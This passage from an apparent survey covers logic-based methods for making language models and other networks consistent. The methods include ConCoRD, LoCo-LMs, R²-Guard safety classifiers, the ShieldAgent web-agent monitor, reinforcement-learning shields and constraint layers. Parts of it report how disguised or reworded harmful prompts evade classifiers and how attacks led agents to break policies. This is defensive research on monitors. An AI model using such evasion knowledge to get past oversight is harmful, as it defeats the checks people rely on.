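Writing thousands of rules by hand is slow. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* with ConCoRD, which uses a text-inference model to estimate whether one answer entails or contradicts another. If the model gives a relation a probability of 0.85, ConCoRD multiplies the score of any set of answers that breaks the relation by 0.15. In the running example, this reduces "A only" from 0.63 to 0.09, so the solver chooses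 "both", at 0.27. Another setting controls the weight of the answering model relative to the inference model. Mitchell and colleagues tuned it on held-out questions and found that adjusting the other settings could not make up for some poor values.

On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 from 83.1 to 91.4 and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. The starting score was much higher than in the earlier study, so the two systems' gains are not directly comparable. When Mitchell and colleagues used the hand-written rules instead of the detected relations, consistency rose to 93.4% but F1 fell to 86.2, even though the rules had helped to produce the test labels.

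ConCoRD needs no new rules for a new subject, so Mitchell and colleagues also tried it on questions about photographs. It raised the accuracy of one model from 65.6% to 70.6% and of a stronger one from 78.4% to 80.4%. The share of photographs with every question answered correctly rose by five to six percentage points. The method requires a batch of related questions and extra computation each time, and the best inference model differed between tasks.

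### Retraining a language model on facts and rules

The alternative is to put the rules into the training loss. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari did this in LoCo-LMs with semantic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule holds. They read the probability of a statement from the model's answer to a question such as "Is a daffodil a flower?".

Training on a rule alone can make the answers less accurate, as Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) explain in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*. A model can satisfy the rule that flowers are mortal by denying that a daffodil is a flower. They therefore combine each rule with a known fact. Once the loss includes the fact that a daffodil is a flower, the model can satisfy it only by accepting both that a daffodil is a flower and that a daffodil is mortal. If the model gives these statements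 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the loss rises from 0.99 for the rule alone to 1.31. This equals the loss from labelling both statements as true, so the rule has in effect supplied the missing label that a daffodil is mortal.

The full study, *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2025), retrained Macaw on facts about seven of the BeliefBank's animals and plants and tested it on 85 others. In the table, "premise facts" means training included the facts that serve as premises but not those that appear only as conclusions.

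| Method | Facts used in training | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw unchanged | none | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ConCoRD | none | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Labels only | premise facts | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Facts and rules | premise facts | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Labels only | 5% of all facts | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Facts and rules | 5% of all facts | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Labels only | 10% of all facts | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Facts and rules | 10% of all facts | 0.89 | 0.93 |
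| Labels only | 75% of all facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Facts and rules | 75% of all facts | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The rules helped most when labels were missing. With 75% of the facts, ordinary training was slightly more accurate than training with the rules, and equally consistent. This fits the calculation above, since a rule that supplies a missing label adds little when the label is already there. A fairer comparison for the model trained on premise facts would be ordinary training on those facts plus every conclusion that follows from them. The consistency score is also lenient, since the model in the third row scored 0.72 even though it had learned to call nearly everything false.

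Accuracy and consistency carried over to animals and plants that were not in the training data. Experiments with a larger model, Llama-2-7B, showed that generalising to other kinds of rules was harder. The next table gives scores from 0 to 1, averaged over four ways of asking the questions. "Negation" measures how often the model gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. "Reversed implication" tests the contrapositive of each rule, for example that if an albatross is not an animal, it is not a bird.

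| Training | Factual F1 | Implication | Reversed implication | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Labels only | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Negation rules | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Implications and facts | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| All of these rules together | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The model trained on implications followed them almost perfectly but nearly always gave the same answer to a statement and its negation. Its score on the reversed implications barely improved, although they are logically equivalent to the rules it was trained on. Training on negation alone lowered the implication score from 0.45 to 0.14. Combining the rules gave the most balanced result, but factual accuracy was well below the 0.98 reached by training on implications and facts.

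Some degenerate answers don't show up in the averages. When asked to answer "right" or "wrong", the model trained on negation scored a perfect 1.00 on reversed implications and 0.00 on factual F1, probably because it gave almost the same answer every time.

Calanzone and colleagues also trained the model on properties of six broad classes, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 narrower ones. Factual F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and agreement with implications from 0.41 to 0.80, but agreement with reversed implications fell from 0.84 to 0.59. Retraining with the combined rules slightly worsened predictions of ordinary text, raising perplexity from 52 to 62. However, the retrained Macaw needed no solver and answered the test questions in about two thirds of the time ConCoRD took.

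### Consistency of newer language models

Two studies from 2026 measured consistency in more recent models without training them on rules. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and four variants of each, such as one with a double negation or a reversed implication. A model counted as consistent on a question only if it answered all five versions correctly. The table shows percentages from tests in April 2026. "High reasoning" means the model worked through each problem at length before answering.

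| Model | Original question correct | All five versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 |

Some of the gap between the columns would appear even if errors were independent. A model that got each version right 98.9% of the time would then get all five right 94.6% of the time. Both GPT-5.4 models without extra reasoning fell well short of that. GPT-5.4-mini answered both the original question and its reversed form correctly in only 72.4% of cases, compared with 98.7% when the question was only changed to the passive voice. It therefore struggled more with the logic than with unfamiliar wording, much as the Llama model trained on implications did.

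More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's consistency on nested negations from 50% to 94%, but lowered it from 92% to 20% on questions with words such as "all" and "some". On those questions, the model wrongly answered "cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250.

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* tested the next-word probabilities of language models that had not yet been trained as assistants. One rule was that if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal. The smallest Gemma-3 model, with 270 million parameters, did better than chance on 79.7% of such implications, while the 12-billion-parameter version did so on only 45.2%. On rules about negation, no model in the three model families tested did better than chance on more than about 23% of the examples.

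The decline with size may reflect the measure more than the models' knowledge. After "a golden retriever is a", the words "dog" and "mammal" compete for the same probability. Larger models gave more of it to "dog", which makes the premise more probable than the conclusion and counts against the rule. The paper adjusts the probabilities for the number of plausible next words, but this does not remove the preference for the more specific word. The paper cautions against concluding that larger models reason worse.

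## Weighted rules in safety classifiers and agent monitors

A safety classifier, or guardrail, estimates the probability that a user's message to a language model, or the model's reply, is harmful. Many classifiers score several categories of harm separately, so the scores can contradict each other. Weighted rules can connect the categories. Similar rules can help monitor agents, which are AI systems that act on websites or control machines.

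### How R²-Guard combines harm scores

*R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) starts from existing classifiers, including OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's LlamaGuard, which give a text one probability for each category of harm and one for the general label "unsafe". It then connects these labels with two kinds of rules. Direct rules link a category to the general label, for example "self-harm implies unsafe". Indirect rules link categories to each other, for example "instructions for self-harm imply self-harm". An expanded version of the paper (Kang and Li, 2025) lists 35 direct and 17 indirect rules.

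The program considers every way of assigning true or false to the categories and to "unsafe". It gives each assignment y the score

F(y) = p(y) · exp( Σ w · r(y) )

Here p(y) is the product of the classifiers' probabilities for the values in y, and r(y) is 1 if y satisfies a rule and 0 if it doesn't. The final probability that the text is unsafe is the total score of the assignments where "unsafe" is true, divided by the total score of all assignments.

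This formula gives the same distribution as the projection of Hu and colleagues. Since r(y) = 1 − v(y), the exponent equals Σ w − Σ w · v(y). The first sum is the same for every assignment and cancels in the division, which leaves p(y) · exp(−Σ w · v(y)) / Z. R²-Guard applies this correction at prediction time without retraining the classifiers. It treats their scores as independent before applying the rules, although several classifiers read the same text and may make the same mistakes.

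For example, if a text scores 0.4 for "violence" and 0.3 for "unsafe", the rule "violence implies unsafe" with a weight of 2 raises the probability of "unsafe" to about 0.40.

### Direct rules can only raise the score

A direct rule lowers the score of some assignments where the text is safe and of none where it is unsafe. If a is the probability of the category, the rule multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by

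1 / (1 − a · (1 − e^−w))

With a positive weight, this factor is never below 1. Even a hard rule has a limited effect when the category is uncertain: it doubles the odds of "unsafe" if the category has a probability of 0.5 and multiplies them by ten at 0.9. When several direct rules apply, their factors multiply. In Kang and Li's main example, a text scores 0.48 for "unsafe" and between 0.32 and 0.45 for three categories. The rules raise the probability of "unsafe" to 0.63, which is enough to flag the text even though no single score was above 0.5.

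Indirect rules don't mention "unsafe", so they can't bring the final probability below its starting value, but they can limit how far it rises when related categories don't support a high score. Suppose a text scores 0.8 for self-harm instructions and 0.1 for self-harm, and all the rules are hard. The two direct rules alone multiply the odds of "unsafe" by 5.6. Adding the rule that such instructions imply self-harm reduces the factor to 1.6, because the low score for self-harm makes the high score for instructions less credible. If self-harm scores 0.9 instead, the added rule only reduces the factor from 50 to 46.

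### Computing the sum and setting the weights

With n labels there are 2ⁿ assignments, so 20 categories plus "unsafe" would require scoring about 2.1 million assignments per text. Kang and Li group categories that the rules connect closely and process one group at a time. Four groups of five categories, each scored together with "unsafe", need 4 × 2⁶ = 256 scores. If no rule links categories in different groups, the result is exact, because each group multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by its own factor.

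In Kang and Li's tests, the grouped calculation, which they call a probabilistic circuit, took 0.006 seconds per text instead of 0.112, with the same average accuracy. The total time fell only from 1.45 to 1.35 seconds because running the classifiers takes most of it.

The weights can come from labelled texts or from simulated scores. To simulate scores, the program draws a random score between 0 and 1 for each category and discards draws that contradict an implication. It labels a draw unsafe if any category's score exceeds 0.5, then fits the weights to these labels. This requires no labelled texts, but it can't show which categories the classifiers often get wrong. The 2024 study reports that simulated and real data worked about equally well, while the 2025 version found a further improvement from real data.

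The exact weights seem to matter little. On one test set, Kang and Li gave every rule the same weight and measured the AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), which is high when harmful texts rank above harmless ones. The AUPRC was 0.854 at a weight of 0, 0.922 at 5, 0.931 at 10 and 0.928 at 1,000. Weights learned from simulated scores averaged 5.57 and gave 0.927. Rules with a weight of 1,000, which are almost hard constraints, therefore did as well as rules with learned weights, probably because the category scores already reflect most of the uncertainty.

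### What the rules add

The fairest comparison uses the same category classifiers with and without rules. Without rules, Kang and Li took the highest category score as the probability that a text is unsafe. The table shows AUPRC on six test sets.

| Test set | Highest category score | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mod | 0.876 | 0.926 |
| ToxicChat | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| XSTest | 0.810 | 0.878 |
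| Overkill | 0.879 | 0.921 |
| BeaverTails | 0.797 | 0.830 |
| TwinSafety | 0.653 | 0.758 |
| Average | 0.816 | 0.869 |

The largest gain was on TwinSafety, which Kang and Li built from pairs of similar sentences with different meanings. In one sentence of a pair, Sarah "kills two birds with one stone" by listening to lectures while jogging; in the other, she kills a bird with a stone for fun.

The 2025 version used more classifiers, and the rules raised the average from 0.833 to 0.882. Direct rules alone reached only 0.841, so most of the gain depended on the links between categories. This fits the calculation above, in which indirect rules discount isolated high scores. Indirect rules alone scored 0.436, although under the formula they should leave the probability of "unsafe" unchanged. That test evidently gave "unsafe" an uninformative starting probability, unlike the test with a weight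 of 0.

Taking the highest score is also a crude way to combine classifiers. A small model trained on the same scores, without any logic, would be a stronger baseline and would show how much of the gain requires rules.

Kang and Li also tested harmful prompts disguised to get past a classifier. At a threshold of 0.5, the highest category score detected 74.7% of them on average, and R²-Guard detected 98.7%. But this test contained only harmful prompts, so it did not measure false alarms, and a classifier that flagged every text would have scored 100%. Lowering the threshold for the highest category score would also have increased detection. Comparing the two systems at the same rate of false alarms on harmless prompts would show whether R²-Guard is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones or just flags more of both.

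The AUPRC results are some evidence that R²-Guard doesn't just flag more prompts. XSTest and Overkill test whether classifiers overreact to harmless prompts, and the rules improved the ranking on both. However, a classifier can rank prompts well and still score many harmless ones above 0.5.

The advantage was smaller when another language model had reworded the prompts. In the 2025 version, detection rose from 55.7% to 58.3% for one kind of rewording and from 27.8% to 36.9% for another. The classifier Aegis detected 83.3% of the prompts reworded the first way. Some missed prompts may no longer have been harmful, since the rewording could turn "grab the gun" into "grab the water gun".

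### Comparison with newer safety classifiers

The best single classifier in the 2025 comparison was a version of Aegis, with an average AUPRC of 0.831 against 0.882 for R²-Guard. Newer classifiers often reason in words before they answer. *GuardReasoner* (Liu et al., 2025) reports an average F1 score 21 points above LLaMA Guard 3's on 13 test sets. *RSafe* (Zheng et al.) describes a classifier that accepts a safety policy from the user at prediction time. R²-Guard is similarly flexible, since a designer can add a category by adding a classifier and some rules for it, without retraining the rest. These studies used different tests and measures, so their scores don't show which approach is more accurate.

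The approaches can also work together, because R²-Guard can use any classifier that outputs probabilities for categories. Kang and Li tried seven combinations of three older classifiers, and the rules raised the average AUPRC from 0.830 to 0.875. The gain depended on the classifiers and was only one point with Google's Perspective alone.

Rules can't make up for a category that none of the classifiers recognizes. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests classifiers on categories taken from written policies. On the part based on the EU's AI Act, LlamaGuard 2 had an average F1 score of 0.478 and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail 0.283. If classifiers are this inaccurate, linking their scores through rules may spread their errors.

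### Rules that raise or lower a score

An earlier system for recognizing road signs used rules in both directions. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) combined a main network with separate detectors for shapes, colours and contents. A "permissive" rule leads from a detector to the sign, so it can only raise the sign's probability. A "preventative" rule leads from the sign to a detector. For example, a stop sign must be octagonal, so a stop sign becomes less probable if the shape detector finds no octagon.

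Because the detectors' outputs are fixed, the formula becomes a weighted vote. The log-odds of a sign are a constant, plus the main network's weight if it predicts that sign or minus that weight if it doesn't, plus the weight of each permissive rule whose detector fires, minus the weight of each preventative rule whose detector does not. If the constant is zero and a main network with weight 2 predicts a stop sign, the probability of a stop sign is 0.88. If the octagon detector then fails to fire, a preventative rule with weight 3 lowers the log-odds from 2 to −1 and the probability to 0.27.

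R²-Guard's direct rules are all permissive. A preventative rule, such as "an unsafe text belongs to at least one category", would let low category scores reduce false alarms, but it might also make the classifier miss harms outside the listed categories.

Gürel and colleagues tested 12 types of German road signs under small image changes designed to mislead the main network. The table shows accuracy in percent. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255.

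| Largest change to a pixel | Main network | With detectors and rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 67.3 | 85.4 |
| 8 | 43.1 | 71.8 |
| 16 | 13.5 | 48.9 |
| 32 | 3.6 | 26.1 |

On physically altered stop signs, accuracy rose from 5% to 87.5%, with no loss on unaltered signs. The attacker in these tests knew the main network and targeted only that network, which favours a system with other detectors. Gürel and colleagues also ran tests in which the attacker worked from an imitation of the whole system.

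They proved that adding detectors makes the combined system more accurate if the detectors make independent errors. In a simplified case with n rules of each kind, accuracy is at least 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²), where α is the rate at which detectors support the right answer and ε the rate at which they support the wrong one. With α = 0.8, ε = 0.2 and five rules of each kind, accuracy is at least 97%. The proof doesn't cover a change that fools several detectors at once. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) instead uses proven limits on how far each network's output can change to calculate how far the answer of a Markov logic network can change.

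### ShieldAgent: checking an agent's actions

An agent can cause harm without writing a harmful sentence, for example by deleting a customer's data without permission. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) presents a monitor that checks web agents' actions against written policies. The language model GPT-4o extracts individual requirements from these policies and translates them into logical rules, which can include the order of events. It then splits vague rules into simpler ones that a program can check, and merges duplicates. Human experts may correct the result. The system groups the rules by action, so a request to delete data triggers only the rules about deletion.

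When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent uses search tools and smaller models to decide whether each relevant condition is true. It then computes the probability of the situation with and without the action, and allows the action only if the difference is at least ε, a threshold the user sets.

Suppose a rule with weight 2 requires the user's confirmation for deleting data, and the user has not confirmed. Deleting breaks the rule and not deleting satisfies it, so their relative scores are 1 and e² ≈ 7.4. Normalizing these scores gives probabilities of 0.12 for deleting and 0.88 for not deleting, a difference of −0.76. With confirmation, both options satisfy the rule and the difference is 0. A lower limit of 0 therefore allows the confirmed deletion and blocks the unconfirmed one. A lower limit of −0.5 would also allow an action that breaks a single rule with a weight of up to 1.1.

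Chen and colleagues chose this comparison because a fixed threshold on the probability itself could produce many false alarms. A rule that is broken no matter what the agent does lowers both scores equally, so it does not affect the comparison.

They learn the weights because some extracted rules are wrong and others matter less for a given action. If every rule were hard, a single mistranslated requirement could block all the actions it covers. Training adds a penalty when the difference is negative for a safe action or positive for an unsafe one. As with the energy loss for NeuPSL, setting all the weights to zero would remove the penalty, because every difference would be zero. The result may therefore depend on the starting weights.

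The main test used recorded tasks from six web environments, including an online shop and the software platform GitLab. In each unsafe recording, attacks had led the agent to break at least one policy. The table shows results averaged over two types of attack, and all columns except the last are percentages.

| Monitor | Accuracy | False positives | Violated rules found | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
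| GPT-4o, whole policy at once | 74.6 | 7.1 | 31.5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 81.8 | 16.6 | 72.0 | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 83.1 | 12.5 | 63.0 | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1 | 4.8 | 90.1 | 32.5 |

The 90.1% is the share of violated rules that ShieldAgent identified, not the share of unsafe tasks it caught. Checking one rule at a time treats every rule as hard, since a single apparent violation flags the task. This method produced the most false positives, which is consistent with the argument for learned weights. But ShieldAgent also has better tools and a memory of earlier checks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

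A false positive rate of 4.8% can still be a burden if violations are rare. If one task in 1,000 is unsafe, there are about 48 false alarms for every real violation.

Chen and colleagues also let the monitors give feedback to a working agent. Without a monitor, an average of 45% of the agent's completed tasks followed the policies, compared with 54% with GuardAgent and 64% with ShieldAgent. On GitLab, ShieldAgent raised the share from 23% to 51%, so almost half of the completed tasks there still broke a policy, despite ShieldAgent's high accuracy on recordings.

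### Shields that reweight a policy's actions

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which gives each available action a probability, by rewarding good results. A conventional shield rejects any action that it classifies as unsafe. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, instead multiply each action's probability by the probability that it is safe, then renormalize:

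π⁺(a) = π(a) · P(safe | a) / P(safe)

Here π is the original policy, π⁺ is the shielded one, and P(safe) is the average safety of the original policy's actions. The formula again has the form of the projection, with P(safe | a) in place of exp(−w · v). This factor comes from sensor readings and logical rules about danger, so the designer doesn't choose a separate weight for how strongly to correct the policy.

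In one of their examples, a car's policy accelerates with probability 0.5. A sensor puts the probability of an obstacle ahead at 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If all other actions were completely safe, the policy's average safety would be 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 = 0.64. The shield would lower the probability of accelerating to 0.14/0.64 ≈ 0.22 and raise the average safety to 0.84.

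Yang and colleagues prove that this correction never makes a policy less safe. It raises average safety by the variance of P(safe | a) divided by the old average, and a variance can't be negative. If all actions are equally dangerous, the variance is zero and the shield changes nothing. The proof uses the shield's own model to measure safety, so its guarantee doesn't cover dangers that the model leaves out.

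They trained policies on two simple games and a car-racing simulation, and added a semantic loss that penalizes unsafe policies. With noisy sensors, their policies committed 51% fewer violations than policies without a shield and 25% fewer than policies with a conventional one. Their average rewards were also slightly higher. In car racing, policies with the conventional shield committed 18% more violations than policies without a shield, even with perfect sensors, because the sensors did not capture the car's momentum.

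Looking further ahead helped but required much more computation. In one game, extending the check from one step to three reduced a normalized count of violations from 0.82 to 0.57 but increased the time per evaluation from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. Adding a fourth step increased the time to 27 seconds.

Small risks can also accumulate. If each action has a 1% chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident in 100 actions is 63%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common type of shield, which judges each action by how much it increases the danger, doesn't guarantee any overall level of safety.

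They also prove that no shield can both guarantee an overall limit on risk and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a robot is equally likely to enter either of two rooms, each with a harmless action and one that always causes an accident, and the probability of an accident must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one room meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both does not. The shield's decision depends only on the room the robot has entered, so it can't distinguish between these policies. If it allows the dangerous action in both rooms, the second policy exceeds the limit, and if it blocks the action in either room, it changes a safe policy.

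Heck and colleagues construct shields that track the robot's history and allow as much as possible without exceeding the limit. These shields guarantee safety if the model of the environment is correct, but they may need many recorded histories before they become permissive.

### Learning safety predicates for robots

A robot's camera produces pixels, while safety rules refer to concepts such as "sharp" and "close to a person". In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a network to connect pixels to these concepts, in a system called NEUPRO. An existing vision model finds the objects in an image, and the network gives each ground atom a truth value, such as 0.81 for "the robot is holding the scissors". Experts supply the rules, for example that holding a sharp object close to a person is unsafe.

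These rules have no weights. They define "unsafe" in terms of the network's predictions, so only the truth values are soft. The system multiplies the values within a grounding and combines the groundings of a rule with a smooth version of the maximum:

γ · log Σ exp(x / γ)

Here x is the truth value of a grounding and γ controls the smoothing. This function can exceed the true maximum when there are many groundings. For example, at γ = 0.1, ten groundings that each have a value of 0 give 0.23. During training, errors measured against labels for whole rules can propagate back to the individual predicates, so people don't have to label every predicate in every image.

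Across all seven tasks in a new set of robot images, NEUPRO classified 92% of scenes correctly. Qwen3.5, a vision-language model with nine billion parameters, reached 55% with or without the rules in its prompt. Separate networks trained directly on "safe" and "unsafe" labels averaged 91% over the individual tasks, compared with 98% for NEUPRO. The rules also helped with cases that look alike. Holding a cup above a laptop is unsafe, but holding a towel there is safe, and NEUPRO classified every test scene of both kinds correctly. Without the rules, Qwen3.5 called all the scenes with hard objects safe.

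Each prediction uses one still image, so NEUPRO can't determine whether an object is about to fall. It also has no information about objects the vision model misses, and it can't detect dangers that the rules don't cover.

False alarms stop robots from completing harmless tasks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that Llama Guard raised false alarms on 18.4% of safe tasks when it checked the robot's plans, compared with 2.7% at the perception stage. EMBGuard, another neural guardrail, had a false alarm rate of 26.8% when it checked plans, and the robot completed 45% of the safe tasks, down from 62% without a guardrail. Adding the camera image reduced EMBGuard's false alarms to 18.1% and raised completion to 51%, but it also let more attacks through. AgentSpec, which relies entirely on rules, slowed the robot only slightly.

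## Wrong rules, misread concepts and constraints that cannot be broken

A soft rule divides the odds of a violation by a fixed factor, so a network that is confident enough can outweigh it. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.999 to an engine failure without an emergency landing. A rule with a weight of 2 divides the odds by about 7.4, which lowers the probability only to 0.993. The weight would have to exceed 6.9 to make the violation less likely than not, and a more confident network would require a higher weight. A rule in the training loss offers even less protection, because no step applies it to new inputs after training.

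### How far a penalty falls short

Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this shortfall on 18 tasks in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*. They mainly tested whether language models can write logical rules, but also trained networks with the correct rules for comparison. Consistency here is the share of test predictions that satisfy the correct formula. Without rules, it was below 0.70 on the seven tasks in the table. The last column gives the F1 score of an output layer that cannot break the formula, which the next part explains.

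| Task | Consistency, no rules | Consistency, semantic loss | F1, no rules | F1, semantic loss | F1, guaranteed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking types of sushi | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Sudoku | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Geometric shapes, version 1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Reviews | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
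| Road scenes (ROAD-R) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Geometric shapes, version 2 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Semantic loss, the penalty based on the probability that a rule holds, raised consistency on all seven tasks. It reached 1.00 on only two of the 18 tasks, and both were already at 0.99 or above without it. A higher weight might have done better, since Bortolotti and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 1 everywhere and reused training settings they had tuned for the guaranteed layer. But no finite weight would guarantee that the network's outputs satisfy the rule.

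### The semantic probabilistic layer

A guarantee requires a step that removes invalid outputs from every prediction. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, built this step into the last layer of a network. The layer gives an outcome y the probability

p(y) = q(y) · c(y) / Z

Here q is a distribution that the network controls, c(y) is 1 if y satisfies the constraint and 0 otherwise, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the reweighting formula with an infinite weight, except that the labels need not be independent under q.

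The program first compiles the formula into a circuit, as semantic loss does. For the rule that an engine failure (A) implies an emergency landing (B), one such circuit is

(A and B) or (not A and (B or not B))

The same calculation as for semantic loss then gives Z. In the running example, Z = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.7) = 0.37. To find the most probable valid outcome, the program takes the larger input at each "or" instead of adding the inputs. It compares 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for both labels with 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for neither, and chooses both labels.

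The network can also directly set a weight on each input of an "or" in the circuit. Weights of 0.73 and 0.27 on the outer "or", and 0.3 and 0.7 on the inner one, give the same distribution as the hard rule in the running example. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on the outer "or", and 0 and 1 on the inner one, give a probability of one half that both labels apply and one half that neither does. This is the correct distribution for the damaged report described earlier, and independent labels cannot represent it. The weights at each "or" add up to 1, so this version needs no separate normalization, and every choice of weights gives a distribution over valid outcomes only.

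Training maximises the probability of the correct labels under p, so the network learns with the layer in place. Ahmed and colleagues compared it with semantic loss and with an ordinary output layer on three tasks. The first was to find the shortest path through a 4 × 4 grid with missing connections. The second was to predict how a person would rank four types of sushi, given their ranking of six others. The third was to find the route with the lowest total weight across a 12 × 12 map from the video game Warcraft II. The guaranteed layer's outputs were always valid. The table gives the results as percentages.

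| Task | Exactly right, no rules | Exactly right, semantic loss | Exactly right, guaranteed layer | Valid, no rules | Valid, semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | 5.6 | 28.5 | 37.6 | 7.0 | 75.2 |
| Sushi rankings | 1.0 | 15.0 | 20.8 | 2.7 | 69.8 |
| Warcraft routes | 55.0 | 59.4 | 78.2 | 56.9 | 61.2 |

On the Warcraft maps, the ordinary network drew a valid route 56.9% of the time, so at least 21% of the maps went from an invalid route to exactly the right one. But the share of map squares that were correct fell from 97.7% to 96.3%. This can happen because a valid route that goes around the other side of an obstacle differs from the true route in many squares, while a broken route may differ in only a few. Which output is better depends on whether someone has to follow the route, since a broken one can't be followed.

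Ahmed and colleagues also compared their layer with an earlier one that guarantees consistency only for certain kinds of rules. On 11 of 12 tasks where labels form a hierarchy, such as the functions of genes, the new layer predicted the full set of labels correctly significantly more often. On a dataset of microscopic algae, it did so for 58.7% of examples, compared with 48.2% for the earlier layer. Because the outputs of both layers always satisfied the rules, the guarantee cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the new layer can represent which labels occur together.

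The layer's main drawback is the computation its circuit requires. Computing Z takes time proportional to the product of the sizes of the circuits for q and c, and Ahmed and colleagues put the size of the compiled Warcraft formula at 10¹⁰. Some formulas are too large to compile. The layer can also reduce accuracy. In tests by Bortolotti and colleagues, it lowered the F1 score for photographs in 100 classes from 0.52 to 0.35, although its formula was correct. The circuit replaces the ordinary output layer, so the network has to learn different parameters, which are sometimes harder to learn.

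### Correcting one label at a time: CCN+

Another kind of layer adjusts the scores of single labels instead of computing with whole outcomes. In *CCN+*, Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues describe one that works with any requirements in propositional logic, which has no variables. Before training, a program orders the labels and turns each requirement into a limit on the last label in that requirement. At prediction time, the layer goes through the labels in that order and changes a score only if it lies outside the limits set by earlier labels.

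In the running example, the layer raises B from 0.3 to 0.9 if A comes first, and lowers A from 0.9 to 0.3 if B comes first. With a threshold of 0.5, both answers are valid, but only one includes an engine failure.

Limits can also contradict each other. Suppose an engine failure implies an emergency landing, and a flight cancelled before take-off implies no emergency landing. If the failure scores 0.9 and the cancellation 0.8, the landing's score must be at least 0.9 and at most 0.2. To prevent this, the program works out in advance that a failure and a cancellation cannot both occur under these rules. The layer then lowers the cancellation's score to 0.1 before it processes the landing's, which can now be 0.9. The number of these derived rules can grow quickly when many rules share labels.

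CCN+ also adapts the training loss to the corrected scores, so the network can learn from the requirements. In the reported experiments, it was more accurate than ordinary networks and earlier methods across 19 datasets, including one about driving. *PiShield* (2024) offers layers of this type as ready-made software. A designer can use them during training or only at prediction time, and can write requirements as logical formulas or linear inequalities.

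### Results on road scenes

Several of these methods have been tested on ROAD-R, the collection of driving videos with 243 requirements for 41 labels. Most of the requirements are simple. Giunchiglia and colleagues count 214 that forbid two labels from applying together, such as a red and a green traffic light. Two require at least one label of a certain type, and nearly all the rest link an action to the road users that can perform it.

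One way to correct a prediction is to set a penalty for changing each label and use a solver to find the valid set of labels with the lowest total penalty. *2022 Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop Poster* (2022) proposes using the model's average precision on a label as the penalty, so the solver tends to change labels that the model often gets wrong. If the average precision is 0.6 for red lights and 0.3 for green ones, a prediction with both becomes a red light. The penalty is the same for every image, so it doesn't account for the model's confidence in a particular prediction. Dickens and colleagues apply NeuPSL to the same problem, with the network's labels as the starting point for finding a valid solution.

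Giunchiglia and colleagues tested six video models with three types of rule penalty, three ways of correcting the output, and three combinations of both. They measured frame mean average precision, which scores how well a model finds and labels objects in each frame. The best system added both a penalty and a correction to a recurrent network. This raised the network's score from 30.78 to 31.81 when a predicted box had to overlap the true one by half, and from 15.98 to 17.27 when it had to overlap by three quarters. At least 92% of the network's predictions broke a requirement before the change, and none did afterwards.

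Each of the six models improved with at least one of the nine variants. However, choosing the best of nine favours the rules, because some variants will score higher by chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models could comply fully with the rules without losing accuracy than that the rules help them recognize road scenes.

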